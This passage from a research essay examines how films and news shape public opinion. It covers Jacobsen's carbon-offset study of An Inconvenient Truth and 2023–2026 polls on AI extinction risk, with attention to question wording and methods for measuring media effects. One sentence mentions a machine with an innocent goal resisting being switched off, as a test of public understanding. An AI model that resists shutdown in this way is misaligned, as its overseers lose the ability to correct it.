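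Suppose, for example, that people in the nearby areas bought 100 offsets in an ordinary month and 180 when the film was showing, while purchases further away rose from 20 to 24. People further away bought 20 percent more without easy access to the film, so people nearby would have been expected to buy 120 without it. They bought 180, so the estimated effect of the film is a 50 percent increase.

Jacobsen's estimate for June and July 2006 was also about 50 percent, with a range of 45 to 63 percent depending on the statistical model. He found weaker evidence of a smaller effect in August and September, and by October the effect was close to zero. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered a year, so he also checked whether purchases rose again in the summer of 2007, when satisfied buyers would have renewed, and found that they did not. However, Carbonfund sent no specific renewal reminders, so some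 buyers may have forgotten.

The percentage sounds large because few people bought offsets. The increase amounted to 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund. Jacobsen calculates that if other sellers had the same increase, the film led people to offset about as much carbon dioxide as 5,500 American households produce in a year.

### Why this is better evidence than a survey of cinema-goers

Jacobsen's data are payments rather than survey answers, so buyers had to spend money to be counted and had no reason to say what they thought a researcher wanted to hear.

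Jacobsen compared everyone in the nearby areas, including people who didn't see the film, with everyone in the areas further away, so his comparison also doesn't depend on who chose to see it.

On average, 38 percent of adults in the nearby areas had a university degree, compared with 26 percent in the others, so a simple comparison of their purchases would have mixed up the effect of education with that of the film. Jacobsen instead compared how purchases changed in each group, which removed any difference that stayed the same throughout. This also removed anything that affected both groups equally, such as national news or the habit of buying offsets as Christmas presents.

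Something else could still have increased purchases only in the nearby areas. It would have had to start when the film opened and fade as the film left cinemas, because the two groups followed similar trends before and afterwards. The estimated increase was also larger within 5 miles of a showing (50 percent) than between 5 and 10 miles (26 percent), although the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

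The design still has weaknesses. The distributor chose where to show the film and favoured areas with more liberal voters, though Jacobsen found no clear sign that this changed the result. The gap between the groups also shifted in September 2007 for reasons he could not identify, so it sometimes changed without the film.

His estimate measures the effect of the film's arrival in an area, including the local attention it attracted, rather than the effect of watching it. He estimates that only about 2 percent of people in the nearby areas saw the film in a cinema. If these viewers normally bought offsets as often as their neighbours, they would have had to buy 26 times as many as usual to raise the total by half. Viewers were probably already more likely to buy offsets, and some buyers may only have read a local review or talked to a friend.

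### What carries over to films about AI

The same publicity problem would affect studies of *The AI Doc*, which reached Netflix during a wave of AI news that non-viewers heard too. Researchers could address this by recruiting volunteers, randomly choosing half to watch the film immediately, and questioning everyone before the viewing, soon after it and three months later. The other half could watch at the end. Unlike Jacobsen's method, this would work for a streamed film, which everyone can access at once. He could not test the effect of the DVD of Gore's film because it also became available to everyone at once.

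Small audiences also make a film's effects hard to measure. Jacobsen decided against studying electricity use because a 10 percent cut by every viewer would have lowered average use in the nearby areas by only 0.2 percent, too little to detect. *The AI Doc* sold roughly 106,000 cinema tickets in North America, so no national poll could have detected its direct effect on cinema audiences.

The nuclear findings apply less easily to films about AI, because Americans knew what a nuclear explosion looked like long before 1983. Fiske reports that people surveyed in 1954 and 1982 described similar images of nuclear war, including ruined cities and nobody left alive. *The Day After* added details to a picture viewers already had. Many viewers get their picture of an AI catastrophe from the hateful machines in *The Terminator*, so a film about AI has to replace that image as well as explain the danger.

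Opinions on AI may also be easier to change than opinions on nuclear weapons were in 1983, after people had been forming them for nearly forty years. In the Harvard survey, people new to the subject changed their views the most. That would be a reason to expect larger effects than in 1983, though not necessarily more lasting ones.

Gore could show measurements of what he was warning about, such as rising temperatures. A film about AI can show AI systems' rising test scores, but these measure what the systems can do, not whether people will lose control of them. The scores support the first step of the argument for existential risk, that AI is becoming more capable, but the later steps rest on reasoning.

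In the closing credits, Gore also told viewers to change a light bulb, drive less and plant a tree. People cannot buy an equivalent of the carbon offset for AI risk, so film-makers mostly have to ask for political action, as the freeze campaigners did. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people less in their opinions than in how often they thought about the danger and whether they believed citizens could prevent it. *The Day After* made viewers think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks but, if Schofield and Pavelchak are right, weakened their belief that citizens could prevent it. *The AI Doc* asks viewers to contact their representatives. To test whether they did, researchers would need congressional offices to release dated counts of messages about AI, and could then compare districts with and without a cinema showing the film.

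## What polls show about public views of AI risk

National polls on AI and extinction are fairly recent, but newspaper archives go back much further. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who appears in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, studied three decades of *New York Times* coverage of AI. According to a summary by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), interest grew after 2009 and coverage was more often positive than negative, though worries about ethics and loss of control increased in the later years. Despite its title, the 2017 paper measures what one newspaper's journalists wrote, and readers may not have agreed with them.

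Other press studies suggest that the tone of coverage varies by country and over time. In a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about Lee Sedol's 2016 Go match against a Google program, the Chinese journalists more often portrayed the program as no threat. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, headlines about AI became more frequent and more negative, and regional papers contributed most to the change.

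### Agreeing with a statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for AIPI that July, 70 percent agreed with the statement, according to Kestin and Soares. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 Harvard students about the same statement in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed.

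A gap of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that concern fell between 2023 and 2024. The students were younger than the voters and all attended one elite university. They may have known more about AI, trusted the signatories less, or been more willing to disagree with a pollster.

People can also agree with the statement without saying what they would give up for the new priority, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree as sincerely as someone who puts it at one in two. In British polls, people have judged each danger separately. In *Human extinction 2022* (2022), YouGov asked 1,747 British adults what would be the more likely cause if humanity did go extinct. Technology, which included nuclear weapons as well as AI, was chosen by 27 percent, while 51 percent chose an environmental cause.

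A year later, YouGov found that 64 percent of Britons wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The figure had been 27 percent in 2016 and 44 percent the year before, so concern was already rising before most of the programmes about extinction. More people wanted plans for nuclear threats (88 percent) and pandemics (87 percent), the two dangers the American statement places beside AI. About as many wanted plans for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64 percent) and meteorites (62 percent) as for AI.

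### Thinking of AI without a prompt

Far fewer people name AI when the question doesn't mention it. When researchers asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9 percent included AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons.

During the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, newspapers were full of warnings about the future of humanity. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18 percent of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to human survival, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

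AI is also well down the list of national problems. Between 3 and 28 June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults about the important issues facing the country (ONS, 2026). The most common answers were the cost of living (88 percent), the health service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent). When asked how AI might harm them, people mostly worried about fake news, the use of their personal data and cybercrime.

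An American ranking from the same spring seems to place AI much higher. Chapman University asked 1,221 adults about their fears in April 2026, and 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which put it third on the list. Harm to the economy from AI came seventh. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports in its headline that AI has entered the top ten for the first time, but the university had never before included questions specifically about AI, so there is no earlier ranking to compare. Neither of the two AI fears in the top ten is about extinction.

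### Polls on extinction, October 2025 to November 2026

YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said somewhat or very likely. The question gave no time frame. It asked what people expect, so the word "fear" in the article's title goes beyond what the poll measured.

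The next large poll came in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The subheading of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes them as about two-thirds who "warn of moderate risk", which omits that more than half of them had chosen a stronger answer.

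Public First asked the same question in five other countries. In France, 62.3 percent of 2,094 adults saw at least a moderate risk, almost the same share as in the United States, while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. About 53 percent of Britons were willing to let their country fall behind in AI if this made the technology safer and more responsible.

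On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But when people had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found more concern about human misuse than about autonomous AI. Most of the programmes in this history concentrate on autonomous AI.

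Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. One third saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65 percent) or leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62 percent).

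In November the German digital industry association Bitkom published a survey of 1,006 people aged 16 or over. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 49 percent feared an AI system acting on its own could wipe out humanity, though 56 percent still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. This fear was more common among people aged 65 or over (61 percent) than among those under 30 (34 percent). In the Ipsos poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

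Before the September warnings, YouGov found that 75 percent of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, which left limited room for a rise afterwards. The British polls from late September that relate to the warnings deal mainly with regulation and behaviour.

### How one belief produces different answers

None of the national polls above asked for a percentage. A hypothetical person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and answers all the American questions honestly illustrates how much the polls' wording matters.

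| Poll | Question, in substance | Share giving the more worried answers | Likely answer from someone who thinks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority? | 70% | Agree |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% | Unlikely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% | Moderate or significant |
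| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% | Somewhat or very concerned |
| ABC News and *Washington Post*, October 2026 | Is there a high risk of human extinction? | 33% | Could be either |

The results in the table differ mainly because the polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend in opinion. The same person would count as worried in three of the polls, as unworried in one and perhaps either way in the last. If the results were a trend, concern would have risen by 20 points in a year and then fallen by 40 in two weeks.

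A poll question's format affects the answers, as does its wording. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to tick every feeling they had about advances in AI, and 47 percent ticked "concerned". Six months later, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, which sounds like a much stronger worry. However, Quinnipiac asked everyone to choose a level of concern, and answering "somewhat concerned" takes a little less initiative than ticking a box in a list.

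Polls on what to do about AI are also hard to compare. In September, 18 percent of British adults told the polling firm Opinium that development of the most powerful systems should stop altogether, and another 37 percent wanted a pause until there were stronger safeguards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent of Americans said development of powerful systems should stop until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted AI stopped completely. The American results are easy to reconcile, because the conditional stop in the Quinnipiac poll is closer to a pause.

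Pollsters could measure the effect of wording by giving each half of a sample a different version of the question. Ipsos already asked only half its sample some of its October questions. Without such a test, a difference between two polls could come from the wording, the date, the country or how each firm recruits its respondents.

### What people understand

A poll can record that someone believes AI will destroy humanity without showing that they know the argument for it. The Yahoo News survey gives some reason to doubt that respondents knew it. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 percent thought AI would likely keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, while 63 percent thought it would likely become too advanced for people to control.

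These shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have given both answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 percent thought both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These two beliefs are compatible, since a system less intelligent than people could still do terrible damage if it controlled weapons. But they don't fit the argument that Yudkowsky, Soares and Hinton have been making on television, which starts from the premise of machines smarter than people. Some respondents may have answered "somewhat likely" regardless of the statement.

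More direct tests of public understanding cover AI in general. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2019 British study in which about half of the participants could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that only a minority of Americans could recognise AI in everyday examples. Neither result shows how many people could explain why a machine with an innocent goal might resist being switched off.

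Some studies find that people who are familiar with AI trust it more. But another study, cited in Brauner and colleagues' comparison of experts and the public, found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. A programme that improved understanding could therefore raise concern in some viewers and lower it in others.

### Experts and the public

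The half of the American public that answers "likely" probably doesn't mean more than an even chance, since many people use "somewhat likely" for anything they can imagine happening. AI researchers had to write down a number, which makes it harder to answer that loosely. Their median estimate was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in the following survey, so half the public would be far more pessimistic than researchers if "likely" were taken literally.

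Brauner and colleagues' comparison is fairer in one respect, because experts and the public rated statements from the same list. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts expected more of these developments to happen and saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risks less weight relative to benefits when judging whether a development was good or bad. The two groups were close on medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, and further apart on whether AI should decide court cases or political questions.

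Experts tended to rate the listed developments as more likely than the public did, while in the extinction surveys the public seems more certain of disaster. The results differ mostly because the list included many ordinary developments, and an expert can expect more of those while thinking extinction less likely.

The same team's earlier study of 1,100 Germans examined what makes a development seem good or bad. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96.4 percent of the differences between the average ratings of the 71 statements, with benefits counting for somewhat more. How likely people thought a development was had no significant connection with how good or bad they thought it was. Averaging hides differences between people, so any one person's ratings are less predictable than the percentage suggests. If the pattern applies to television audiences, a programme that only persuades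 viewers that powerful AI is coming soon may not change whether they welcome it.

### Testing the claim that extinction distracts people

In Toronto, Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today or a benefit, and then answered questions about their concerns. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

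Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms whatever they had read. The Ipsos poll of October 2026 fits this result. After a month of news about extinction, twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. They are weaker evidence against Mitchell's wider complaint, because front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also read headlines rather than watching a two-hour film, and their immediate answers don't show what they would have said a month later. The rise in concern is consistent with the result of the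 Harvard event, which had no comparison group.

### Why the timing cannot credit a programme

The table below sets the main polls beside the films, debates and news described earlier.

| Period | Programmes and events | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement; Munk Debate (22 June) | AIPI (July) |
| March and April 2026 | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas (27 March) | Quinnipiac (released 30 March); YouGov (31 March to 2 April); Chapman University (7 to 21 April) |
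| 8 to 18 September 2026 | Coxon resigns (8th); Hinton on *Newsnight* (9th); company heads call for a slowdown; Trump calls the extinction risk a hoax (14th); *The AI Doc* on Netflix (by the 15th); *The Diary of a CEO* debate (17th) | Politico (13 to 15 September); CBS News (16 to 18 September) |
| 27 September to 13 October 2026 | *CBS Sunday Morning* (27 September); Roher and Harris on *Democracy Now!* (8 October) | Quinnipiac (released 30 September); ABC News and *Washington Post* (9 to 13 October) |

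Most of these polls have no earlier result to compare with, so they can't show whether opinion changed or why. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. One exception is Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The period between the two polls included nearly all of the film's cinema run, its release on Netflix, the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the companies. This measure shows hardly any change that a programme could have caused, but the question concerns daily life, and worry about extinction may have risen at the same time.

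According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Films could have produced this pattern if liberals were more likely to watch them, but liberals may equally have been reacting to a president who promotes AI and to the technology executives around him. Polls from September and October 2026 differ on how partisan the subject has become. CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party, and in the Politico poll 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But in the Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

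Chatbots also became part of ordinary life during these years, and half of Britons now use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Using chatbots may make AI seem more powerful, or less frightening. In the Chapman University survey, 46 percent of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. But that gap may exist because people who distrust AI avoid it.

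Worry about jobs grew too. In May 2026, before the summer's incidents, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that 54 percent of UK adults were worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier. People who fear for their jobs may answer every question about AI more gloomily, including questions about extinction. CBS News found that Americans who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

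Older Germans were much more afraid of extinction than younger ones. Broadcasts could explain this, since older people generally watch more television. But older people also tend to use chatbots less, so they may fear AI because they have little experience of it.

Pollsters can ask people what influenced them. In late September, almost one in four British adults told Opinium that warnings about the threat to humanity had made them use AI less or stop using it, though most of them had only cut down, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Opinium's researcher concluded that the warnings were "cutting through" and changing behaviour. But King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had reported on 10 July that 42 percent of people were already deliberately limiting their use of AI, with privacy and security among the main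 reasons. Some of Opinium's respondents may have cut down earlier for those reasons and then accepted the explanation offered in the question. People often misjudge why they changed a habit, so records of their actual AI use would be better evidence.

Audience size is as much of a limit here as it was for Gore's film. Even if each of the 1.6 million first-day views of the *Diary of a CEO* debate had been a different American adult who changed their mind in the same direction, the national figure would have moved only about 0.6 points. Two polls of 2,000 people can easily differ by 3 points by chance alone.

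Researchers could learn more from the existing polls by looking at when each person answered. Public First interviewed Americans from 13 to 15 September, and Trump called the extinction risk a hoax in a post on the 14th. Comparing Republicans who answered before his post with those who answered after it would give a rough estimate of its effect, because little else would have changed in a day. Early and late respondents may differ, so researchers would have to adjust for age, education and past votes. The same method would work for a documentary broadcast at a fixed hour to a large audience, if a pollster was already asking a relevant question that week.
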